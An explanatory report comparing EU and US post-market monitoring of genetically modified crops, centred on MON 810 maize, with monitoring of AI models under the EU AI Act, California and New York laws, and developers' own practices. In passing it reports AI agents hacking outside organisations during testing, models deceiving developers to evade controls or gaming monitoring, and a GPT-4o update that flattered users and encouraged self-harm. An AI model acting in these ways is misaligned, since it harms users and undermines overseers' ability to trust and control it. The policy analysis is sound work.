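# Monitoring AI systems after release: lessons from the surveillance of genetically modified organisms

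## How genetically modified crops are monitored after approval

A genetically modified organism (GMO) is an organism with genetic material altered by genetic engineering. Most GMOs on the market are crop plants, mainly maize, soybean, cotton and oilseed rape, with added genes that let the plant survive a weedkiller or kill the insects that feed on it. A company that wants to sell a GMO in the European Union must first submit an environmental risk assessment, a study of what harm the organism might do to health or the environment and how likely that harm is. After approval, the company must carry out post-market environmental monitoring, which covers both harms the assessment predicted and harms nobody foresaw. Companies have been filing monitoring reports for about two decades, so people designing monitoring for AI systems have a long record to learn from.

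### What trials before approval can miss

One reason to monitor genetically modified crops after approval is that the field trials done beforehand are too few to detect small environmental effects. The US National Research Council's *Environmental Effects of Transgenic Plants* (2002) compares these trials with tests of maize yields. A maize variety that adds five bushels to a yield of 150 per acre, a gain of about 3%, was worth about $5,000 a year to a 500-acre farm at the prices of the time. Breeders need several hundred trials to demonstrate a gain of that size, more than anyone runs for an environmental risk.

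The committee then worked out what a normal-sized trial could detect. It used published counts of the European corn borer, a moth whose caterpillars tunnel into maize, from an experiment with four replicates of each of three environments. The counts varied so much between replicates that an experimenter would need 134 replicates to detect a 10% difference in the insect's density, and ten to detect a twofold difference. The smallest frequency or change that a design can reliably detect is its detection limit, and in a small field trial that limit is high. A small trial that finds no effect can therefore rule out large effects but not moderate ones. The committee pointed out that even a 10% difference in survival could determine whether an endangered species recovers or goes extinct.

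Trials are also short and cover only a few species. The committee cited a reanalysis of a three-year British study of whether modified oilseed rape invades other habitats. The answer changed with the number of sites and, even more, the number of years included, and the errors often exceeded 100%. To check for effects on insects that a crop is not meant to kill, the committee suggested pairs of fields of about 100 acres, one with the modified crop and one with a nearly identical unmodified variety, planted the same way for several years running. Even fields of that size would be too small for studying animals that travel long distances.

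Some effects of a modified crop need more time or a larger scale to appear than a company's test plots can provide in the two or three years before it applies for approval. The guidance that EU regulators still use, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 3 October 2002 establishing guidance notes supplementing Annex VII* (2002), separates direct effects from indirect ones and immediate effects from delayed ones. If a crop makes an insecticide, the death of insects that eat it is a direct effect, and a decline in the animals that feed on those insects is an indirect one. The standard example of a delayed effect is resistance, which develops over years of exposure as the insects that the toxin does not kill survive and breed. Effects may also accumulate over many seasons or from several modified crops in the same landscape.

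More monitoring is not always better. The National Research Council committee warned that a badly designed programme could be ruinously expensive and still produce data that nobody can interpret. It wanted any test of the original risk assessment to start from a specific hypothesis, which is easy to form only for a harm that somebody has already thought of.

### Two kinds of monitoring

Annex VII of the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) sets two objectives for a monitoring plan. The first is to confirm that the risk assessment's assumptions about possible harms are correct. The second is to identify harms to health or the environment that the risk assessment did not anticipate.

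Case-specific monitoring serves the first objective by testing a particular risk or assumption named in the risk assessment, over a set period, with measurements chosen for that purpose. Under the guidance notes from the Council of the European Union, a company may leave it out where the risk assessment found no risk or a negligible one, and the plan should include a predicted harm only if monitoring could help confirm or reject the assumption about it. What the company measures depends on the crop. A soybean that only tolerates a weedkiller makes no insect toxin, so there is no reason to check nearby insects for resistance to one.

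General surveillance serves the second objective, and the guidance notes describe it as a "look – see" approach. It relies mostly on routine observation, runs for longer than case-specific monitoring and may cover a wider area. According to the notes, predicting unforeseen effects is very difficult if not impossible, and the company largely decides where to monitor and what to measure. Companies may use existing networks set up for other purposes, such as crop inspections, veterinary monitoring and nature surveys.

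Companies must carry out general surveillance for every GM plant approved in the EU, but case-specific monitoring only where the risk assessment has found a potential risk or an uncertainty that needs watching. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses monitoring plans and reports for the European Commission, stated this rule when it updated its guidance in 2011.

In June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation that relaxes monitoring for some plants made with newer techniques, which edit a plant's own genes or add genes from plants it could breed with. Plants whose changes could also have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding will no longer fall under GMO law, according to the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*. The rest will stay under it, but in the text published by the Council of the European Union, an applicant may omit a monitoring plan if it can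 justify this using earlier releases, the risk assessment and the expected scale of use. The rules apply from 17 July 2028, according to GMP+ International's *New EU regulation on new genomic techniques adopted*. Plants that carry genes from unrelated species, as most GM crops now on sale do, will still be subject to the full monitoring requirement.

Both kinds of monitoring need to measure changes against a baseline, the state of affairs without the product. Under the guidance notes, companies should establish it before looking for effects. Where the environment changes a lot from year to year, they can instead compare areas with and without the crop at the same time. Weather, pesticides or a change in farming practice might explain a fall in butterfly numbers, so Annex VII calls for further assessment before anyone attributes such a change to the GMO. The annex also tells companies to consider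 how they would confirm a harm and make protective measures possible. It sets no triggers, which are results fixed in advance that oblige someone to investigate or act.

### MON 810

Nearly everything the EU has learned about monitoring modified crops in the field comes from one maize, MON 810. It is a Bt crop, a plant engineered to make an insect-killing protein from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. The protein, Cry1Ab, kills the caterpillars of the European corn borer and the Mediterranean corn borer, two of the most damaging maize pests in Europe. Monsanto developed MON 810, and Bayer, which has since bought Monsanto, now files the monitoring reports. EFSA's latest review of the crop, *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report on the cultivation* (Messéan, Devos and colleagues, 2026), gives the area grown in 2024 as 70,317 hectares, about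 46% more than the year before, with 69,411 hectares in Spain and 906 in Portugal.

The predicted harm is that insects will become resistant to the toxin, and the company's plan for delaying this combines a high dose of toxin with a refuge. The plants make so much toxin that a caterpillar with one copy of a resistance gene still dies, and only caterpillars with two copies survive. Farmers also plant a refuge, which is a strip or field of non-Bt plants near the Bt maize where susceptible insects can live. The few resistant moths that emerge from the Bt field then mostly mate with susceptible moths from the refuge. Their offspring inherit one copy of the gene, so the toxin kills them. Without a refuge, resistant moths are more likely to mate with each other. Anyone who grows more than 5 hectares of MON 810 must plant a refuge, and EFSA considers that this requirement also applies to neighbours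 whose small fields together exceed that area.

Case-specific monitoring of MON 810 consists of checking that farmers plant refuges and testing insects from Spanish fields in the laboratory. General surveillance consists of farmer questionnaires, a complaint system and a yearly search of the scientific literature. Messéan and colleagues found no evidence of unexpected harm in the 2024 results, but they could not rule out that the Mediterranean corn borer in north-eastern Spain is becoming less susceptible to the toxin.

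### From application to annual report

A company applying today for approval of a new crop of this type would send a dossier, including the risk assessment and a monitoring plan, to the national authority of one member state. If the crop is for food or feed, the application follows Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003. The national authority passes the application to EFSA, which should give its opinion within six months, though any request for more information extends the deadline. For seed that farmers will sow, EFSA must ask a national authority to carry out the environmental risk assessment. The Commission then drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it.

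If a crop is approved, its monitoring plan becomes part of the approval decision, according to the European Commission's *About monitoring plans and reports*. A company that neglects the plan therefore breaches its approval. The company, now the authorisation holder (EFSA uses "consent holder"), may pay consultants or ask farmers to do the observing, but it stays legally responsible for the monitoring.

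Crops for uses other than food or feed are approved under the 2001 Directive instead. The Directive's articles on EUR-Lex give the national authority 90 days to write its assessment, and the other member states and the Commission 60 days to object. The written consent must always specify monitoring requirements, and the results must be public. If the company learns of a new risk, it must immediately take protective measures and inform the authority, which has 60 days to propose whether to change or end the consent. A member state with new evidence of a risk may also provisionally ban the product on its own territory. Under the food and feed regulation, EFSA can issue an opinion on whether an authorisation still meets the conditions, and the Commission can modify, suspend or revoke the authorisation.

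After approval, monitoring follows a yearly cycle. In the most recent one for MON 810, the report for the 2024 growing season covered July 2024 to June 2025. The Commission received it on 21 November 2025 and asked EFSA on 30 January 2026 to evaluate it. Messéan and colleagues published their assessment on 3 August 2026, by which time farmers had sown two more crops. EFSA gives conclusions and recommendations, and the Commission decides what to do about them. The reviewers noted that several recommendations from earlier years remain unaddressed.

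An authorisation normally lasts ten years. To renew one for food or feed, the holder must apply at least a year before it expires and attach the monitoring results for the regulator to consider. The authorisation to grow MON 810 maize has never been renewed, although Monsanto applied in 2007. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 22 April 1998 concerning the placing on the market* (1998) cleared the maize for the market, and France gave formal consent that August, according to the European Parliament's *Genetically modified organisms GMOs* (2009). Both steps came under an older directive, before such monitoring was compulsory, and Monsanto began general surveillance voluntarily in 2005.

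The application to keep growing MON810 maize is still pending, according to both *Through its silence, the European Commission has been keeping Mon810 maize authorised*, from Inf'OGM, a campaign group critical of GMOs, and *Bayer Submits Application for Second Renewal for Import and Processing*, from ISAAA, a body that promotes them. The old approval stays valid until the European Commission decides. MON810 has the longest monitoring record of any GM crop in the EU, but the Commission has never made the decision that this record was supposed to inform.

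It is also the only GM plant that farmers may grow commercially in the EU, according to Inf'OGM. Dozens of other GM crops are authorised for import. The four that the Commission approved or renewed in December 2025 may be imported as food and feed but not planted (European Commission, *Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops*, 2025). Authorisation holders must carry out general surveillance for imported crops too, though grain on its way to a mill has far less opportunity to affect the environment than a plant in a field. General surveillance therefore covers many GM crops, but there has been very little cultivation to observe.

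### The United States

American farmers grow far more GM crops, under much lighter monitoring rules. The US has no single GMO law. Since 1986, a federal policy has divided regulation among three agencies according to the powers they already had. The Department of Agriculture considers whether a modified plant could harm other plants, as a pest or weed would. The Food and Drug Administration reviews the safety of food and feed, mostly through voluntary consultations with developers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides, including the toxin in Bt crops.

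The EPA requires companies that sell Bt crops to test insect populations for resistance and to ensure that farmers plant refuges. The reasoning, as the National Research Council committee reconstructed it, closely resembles case-specific monitoring. Research before approval had shown that pests had the genetic capacity to evolve resistance. Scientists put what they knew of the insects' biology into simulation models, and regulators used the results to set restrictions on planting. Some key numbers in the models were still uncertain, so the restrictions might have been too strict or too lax. Measuring the frequency of resistance genes in the field would show which, and the regulator could then adjust the restrictions.

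Developers of most other GM crops have no comparable duty. Once the Department of Agriculture has decided that a weedkiller-tolerant soybean poses no plant-pest risk, the developer can sell it without monitoring its environmental effects, and the American system has no equivalent of general surveillance. In 2002 the committee recommended testing whether pre-approval assessments were adequate for all the main types of risk, preferably with public scientists involved to avoid conflicts of interest. It also noted that little money was available. The department's grant programme for research on biotechnology risks had $1.9 million for fiscal year 2000, most of it for small-scale studies. Existing wildlife and habitat surveys could not easily fill the gap, because many had vague objectives and weak links to decision-makers.

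### The same problem with AI

Frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability available, put regulators in a similar position. Before release, a developer tests a model for a limited time on tasks that its testers have thought of. Then very large numbers of people use it for their own purposes. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, while a service that handles ten million conversations a day will produce about 100 cases daily. Other harms, like resistance in corn borers, may build up only through use, as people share ways around a safeguard or come to depend on a model's advice. Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents, though they define the term differently. Reporting can help only after somebody has noticed the harm and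 connected it to the model, and harms that nobody predicted are hard to notice.

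## What AI developers must monitor after release, and what they do

As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a frontier AI model to report serious incidents, but not to write a monitoring plan for the model itself. The Act requires monitoring plans for high-risk AI systems. These are systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and systems that act as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. A frontier model falls under this requirement only when someone builds it into such a system.

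### Monitoring plans for high-risk systems

Article 72 of the Act places the duty on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Some of the data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system. The data must allow the provider to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

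The provider bases its monitoring on a plan kept in the system's technical documentation. Most high-risk AI systems do not need a regulator's approval before sale, so a regulator may not read the plan until something has gone wrong. A GM crop's monitoring plan, by contrast, becomes part of the approval decision.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, loosened the rules on what a monitoring plan must contain. The original wording, reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, required the Commission to adopt a binding template and a list of mandatory elements by 2 February 2026. The Commission then proposed to drop the harmonised plan, which the Council of the European Union summarised as offering "more flexibility". The final text kept a template but moved it into guidance, which is due by 2 September 2027 and does not bind providers. Regulators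 may therefore receive plans that are hard to compare.

The Omnibus also changed when the main rules for high-risk systems take effect. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the operative text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

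The Omnibus did not postpone Article 72 or the article on incident reports, which are in a different chapter of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, treats both as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in many regulated products. The practical effect is unclear, because the Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check. A provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor yet.

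### Reporting serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system has led, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers of high-risk systems report such incidents under Article 73, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* reproduces in full. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must also meet a deadline that runs from the day the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The provider must investigate and take corrective action, but it must not alter the system in a way that could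 affect a later evaluation of the causes before informing the authorities. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

Reports normally go to the market surveillance authority (the body that enforces product rules) in the country where the incident occurred. Since the Omnibus, some go instead to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models. This applies when the same company or corporate group developed both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model it is built on, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The AI Office can more easily notice the same fault in several products built on one model, because a national authority receives reports only of incidents on its own territory.

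Providers still lack official guidance on borderline cases. The Commission published a draft for consultation in September 2025 (European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025)), nearly two months after the final version was legally due. The final version had not appeared when the Omnibus became law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

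### Frontier models and the Code of Practice

The Act's rules for frontier models apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Ansari (2026) objects in *Beyond Training* that such thresholds ignore what happens after training. A developer can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer or connecting it to tools, so a model below the threshold could become dangerous in use without triggering any duty to monitor it. The Commission can close part of this gap by designating such models, but it must first notice the change.

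*Article 55*, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks from the model's use. Providers must also keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The duties began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

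In July 2025, the Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The safety and security chapter explains how to monitor a model, which Article 55 does not. Developers can use the voluntary Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but those that don't follow it must demonstrate compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

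Signatories of the Code commit to gathering information about a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects after release, and to using it to judge whether the risk is still acceptable. The Code suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, log analysis that protects privacy, and searches of public forums for signs of misuse. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model. A company that builds its own products on the model must monitor it in those products too.

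The Code also covers who inside the company does this work. Its eighth commitment requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists them as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people responsible must have adequate staff, money, information and computing power. The report concentrates on the division of responsibilities because, in its view, that part most needs clarification.

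It is less certain how far the Act applies to a model that causes harm during testing, before release. In October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that OpenAI's incident in July was reportable but that similar future incidents may not be.

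### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they identify and respond to such incidents. They must also send the state a summary, every three months by default, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

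California's law defines an incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The law limits catastrophic risks to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Even if no one is injured, the developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, provided the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

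New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law, but its reporting deadline is shorter. Developers will send their reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Federal law could override both statutes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers must still comply with both laws unless Congress or a court overrides them.

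| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | National authority, or in some cases the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| Code of Practice (signatories) | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |
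| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved in the harm, and in California it starts when the developer discovers the incident. No fixed deadline runs from the harm itself, so a company that takes a year to connect a harm to its model can still report on time.

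### How developers monitor in practice

Developers monitored how their models were used before any of these laws applied, partly to catch abuse and partly to learn what customers wanted. Their fastest tool is the misuse classifier, a model that checks prompts or answers for a defined kind of harm, such as help with making a biological weapon. It can run during a conversation, which lets the company block an answer or flag an account. In early 2025 Anthropic tested such classifiers on 10,000 synthetic prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and the model refused only slightly more harmless requests. However, a classifier finds only the kinds of harm defined for it, and a user can spread a harmful project over several innocent-looking conversations.

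Anthropic designed Clio, which it described in 2024, to find patterns that nobody had specified beforehand. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations and arranges the rest in a hierarchy that analysts can browse without reading anyone's messages. On about 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. On real traffic, it helped Anthropic find a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, although no single conversation looked suspicious.

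The accuracy test involved topics that made up a sizeable share of the conversations, but rare harms are harder for Clio to find. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, a sample of a million contains about ten cases, and Clio may leave them out because they fall below its minimum group size. Clio also needs logs, and some business customers have contracts under which the developer stores none. Even a complete log covers only the conversation, so it may show that a user asked about stopping a medicine, but not whether the user stopped.

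Usage studies have similar limits and are designed to answer different questions. In 2025, OpenAI and academic economists used automated classifiers to study what people do with ChatGPT, without reading the messages. They found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Their sample excluded users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, users who gave their age as under 18, and banned accounts. Those exclusions are reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but they remove some of the people who matter most for safety monitoring.

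OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish threat reports, which describe accounts they have caught using their models for fraud, hacking or propaganda. Investigators can combine logs with tips from other companies and follow one group across many accounts, which an automated check of single conversations cannot do. But each company chooses which cases to publish, and nobody knows how many campaigns went unnoticed, so a rise in published cases could mean more misuse or better detection.

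User reports can cover consequences that never appear in a log, such as an injury after someone followed bad advice. But users can report a harm only if they notice it and connect it to the model, so someone who believes a false answer has no reason to complain. People who use the model to harm others also have good reason not to report it.

Most of the technology for monitoring models in use already exists. Ansari examined 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. He rated most of them alone, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. More importantly, the mechanisms work only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or moderate skill. They are also much less effective when people run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on their own computers.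 Fine-tuning (further training on new data) can remove safeguards inside the model, and the original developer receives no logs. Privacy also limits monitoring, since checking every query intrudes on users far more than checking a training run does.

### Integration, use and effects

Several organisations each hold part of the information needed to trace a harm to a model. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides this information into three kinds.

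Integration information covers which products and industries use a model. The company that hosts the model usually has this information, such as the volume of requests from each sector or region. Application usage information covers what people use a product for, such as screening CVs or seeking therapy, and how much the product can do through tools such as a web browser. The company that provides the application usually has this information. Impact and incident information covers the effects of that use, and much of it is found outside the AI industry, in surveys, employment statistics and accident reports.

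How much a company knows therefore depends on how it provides its model. OpenAI develops and hosts the model behind ChatGPT and runs the application, so it can observe both integration and use. When the language-learning company Duolingo builds a product on an OpenAI model, Duolingo deals with the users. OpenAI still processes their messages, but Duolingo and its customers may expect OpenAI not to examine them closely. If people run an open-weight model on their own hardware, perhaps no company has either kind of information at scale.

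Stein and colleagues argue that governments should link the three kinds of data. Suppose many employers screen CVs with products built on the same model, and the model is biased against certain names. Each employer's rejections might look unremarkable. Integration data would show how many employers depend on the model, usage data would show that they use it for screening, and employment data could show who was getting fewer jobs. Their position paper does not test whether linking the data would reveal harms sooner. They expect companies to resist, since figures on usage by sector could help competitors find customers.

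The laws in force focus on incidents. Article 72 will eventually require usage data for high-risk systems, but none of the laws described here requires a frontier developer to report regularly how much each industry relies on its models. A regulator could therefore receive a report about a fault in a model without knowing how many hospitals use the model.

### Predicted and unpredicted harms

Most of the AI duties resemble case-specific monitoring, because they start from a list of known concerns. A provider under Article 72 will check its system against requirements already in the Act. Signatories to the Code must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. California's definitions centre on similar catastrophic risks. Misuse classifiers also start from a list, with one category for each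 anticipated harm.

Even developers' lists of predicted harms may be incomplete. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, conclude that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A developer that overlooks a likely misuse will probably not build a classifier for it.

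Monitoring rules cover unpredicted harms less fully than predicted ones. Incident reporting applies to them in principle, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by its result, whether or not anyone foresaw the cause. But the Act does not require frontier developers to search for harms outside the systemic risks they have identified. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* defines post-market monitoring fairly broadly, to include reviewing "experience gained from the use of AI systems" to see whether anything needs correcting, but Article 72 requires this monitoring only for high-risk systems.

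The Code of Practice comes closest to general surveillance. Signatories must consider systemic risks beyond the four on the list, and user feedback, searches of public forums and open-ended log analysis could all reveal unexpected problems. But the Code offers these methods as examples, and a company may choose the ones that suit it. EU law on genetically modified crops, by contrast, requires general surveillance of every approved plant, even if its risk assessment found no problem.

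Slow harms are the least likely to trigger these duties. If doctors gradually lost the ability to read scans because they relied on a model, a hospital or developer might never have a single event to report as an incident.

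## Where the comparison between modified crops and AI holds and fails

Crops and AI models cause harm in similar ways, so the reasons for monitoring modified crops largely apply to AI. The monitoring methods transfer less well, because AI developers can observe far more than seed companies can, and AI models change much faster than crops.

### What crops and AI models have in common

Neither seed companies nor AI developers can test their products in every setting where they will be used, and the danger often depends on the setting. Farmers with different soils, pests and habits plant the same maize seed, and hospitals, schools and fraudsters may use the same AI model. Yusoff's *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, a law article comparing Australia's gene technology law with the EU's AI Act, gives the example of an app that estimates fertility from body temperature. Its risk category can depend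 on whether the maker intends it for conception or contraception. A note-taking tool may count as minimal risk, but if it invents a symptom and a doctor relies on the note, it has influenced a medical decision.

Some harms appear only at scale. Corn borers face little pressure to evolve resistance when there are only a few Bt fields, but much more when such fields fill a region. Many AI products depend on a few models, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a bias or security flaw in a popular model can therefore cause failures in many products at once. Other harms build up slowly in individual users. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI throughout its life, lists dependency, loss of skills and the replacement of human company.

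Harm also depends on what people do with the product. MON 810 stays effective only if enough farmers plant refuges. Apple trees engineered to resist disease could be harmless themselves but still damage wildlife if growers responded by planting more intensively managed orchards. Likewise, a model's small error rate matters more once doctors stop checking the notes it writes. Monitoring therefore has to cover how farmers and users behave as well as the product.

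In both industries, the maker knows the most about the product and has the most to lose from bad news. Yusoff accepts that AI companies know their systems in detail but argues that they are neither independent nor well equipped to assess harms. Under the Australian law, the applicant supplies information and a public regulator assesses the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that developers and users report incidents, partly because this would narrow the gap between what companies know and what governments know.

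### Logs, updates and speed

The biggest advantage AI monitoring has over crop monitoring is that a developer hosting its own model can record every prompt and answer, then search those records for a problem nobody had thought of at the time. A seed company cannot observe its customers' fields, so it asks farmers what they noticed. The developer's advantage lasts only as long as the logs are kept. Ansari reports that Google's Vertex AI platform requires 60 days of logging for certain powerful models, including some of Anthropic's. If a platform deletes its logs after that, an investigator who learns of a harm a year later will have no logs to search.

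Breeders may cross an approved crop such as MON 810 maize into new varieties, but the inserted gene stays the same, so observations from 2010 still help in assessing the plants growing today. AI developers update their models repeatedly, and evidence about one version may not apply to the next. However, they can undo a bad change, while a seed company has no comparable way to correct plants already in the ground. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

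AI products spread faster than crops, in weeks rather than seasons. ChatGPT gained an estimated 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. A yearly reporting cycle like the one for MON 810 would be too slow for such a product. But rapid adoption also produces evidence quickly. Even a rare fault will occur many times on the first day of a popular service, so a developer with good detection could find it within days.

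A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring. Tse and colleagues list the ability to game monitoring among the flaws that products can inherit from a shared model.

### No unmodified field

Ecologists can compare a modified crop with unmodified plants nearby, but a comparison group for AI is much harder to find. People who never use chatbots differ from those who do in age, work and education. They also live among users, so AI affects them anyway, for example when they compete for a job against applicants who used it.

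If reports of harm from AI double in a year, the models may have become more dangerous, or twice as many people may be using them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) concludes that incident counts can't distinguish between these explanations without a separate estimate of exposure, meaning how much people use the systems. It also finds no validated methods for monitoring AI after deployment.

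Averages over all users can mislead too. *The Watchtower Imperative* gives the example of a sudden rise in the length of chatbot sessions, which might reflect healthy interest among adults but emotional dependency among adolescents. It therefore recommends a separate baseline for each age group.

Developers' one partial substitute for the unmodified field is to give an update to a random sample of users and compare them with everyone else. Such a trial can show that a new version makes users more dependent than the old one, but not whether both versions make them more dependent than they would be without a chatbot. Measuring that requires data from before the product's release, and it is already late to collect such data for the most popular uses.

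### Open models and organisms that spread

The comparison changes when a developer publishes a model's weights. A company that hosts a model can watch how people use it, cut off abusers, strengthen the safeguards or shut it down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the company can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. The developer therefore loses the advantages of logs and reversible updates, and is in a worse position than a seed company, which at least knows who bought its seed.

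*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model also made by OpenAI. People were downloading it more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop distributing the model but could not reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

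Open models also have descendants. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face as family trees, linking each fine-tuned model to the one it was made from. Related models resembled each other, as relatives do in nature. But two models with the same parent tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the parent, which suggests that people who adapt a model often change it in similar directions. Testing the original model may therefore reveal little about the versions in use. Some people remove safeguards on purpose, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned for this purpose. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards by accident.

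Unlike a modified crop, a model does not reproduce by itself. Somebody has to copy it, and the largest models need expensive hardware, which limits who can run or modify them. Releasing the weights openly also makes some monitoring easier, because independent researchers can examine them without the developer's permission. They can learn what the model can do, but not how people are using it.

Ecologists have begun to plan for modified organisms that spread in this way. *Challenges for the Post-Market Environmental Monitoring in the European Union* (Dolezel, Lang and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by staff of the Austrian and German environment agencies, examines fruit trees, a virus that protects citrus trees, freshwater fish and microalgae. The EU has approved none of these for commercial use, so the review deals mostly with possible harms. Some escape routes are well documented, however.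 Fluorescent modified zebrafish have escaped from production ponds in Brazil, and in an experiment modified algae travelled at least 50 metres through the air from an open facility.

Modified fruit trees and fish would require monitoring over a wider area and a longer time than modified maize. Maize stays in the field until the farmer harvests it, but gardeners swap cuttings of fruit trees, and floods can carry fish out of a farm. The reviewers want monitoring to extend to parks, gardens, forests and rivers. They also want it to continue after the authorisation ends, because a carp can live for 25 to 30 years and breed in the wild. An open model likewise needs monitoring for as long as people use it, even if the developer has stopped supporting it. Much of the evidence will be on hosting sites, in public forums and in crime or health records.

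Dolezel and colleagues also recommend a public register of release sites and production facilities, and a method for detecting each modified organism. Hugging Face is a partial register of open models. It lists many of them, along with the models they were built from, but it cannot show who is running a private copy. Detection is harder still, because users can remove the marks that identify a model's output, while a laboratory can test a fish for an inserted gene. Casper and colleagues treat tracing models and their uses as an unsolved technical problem.

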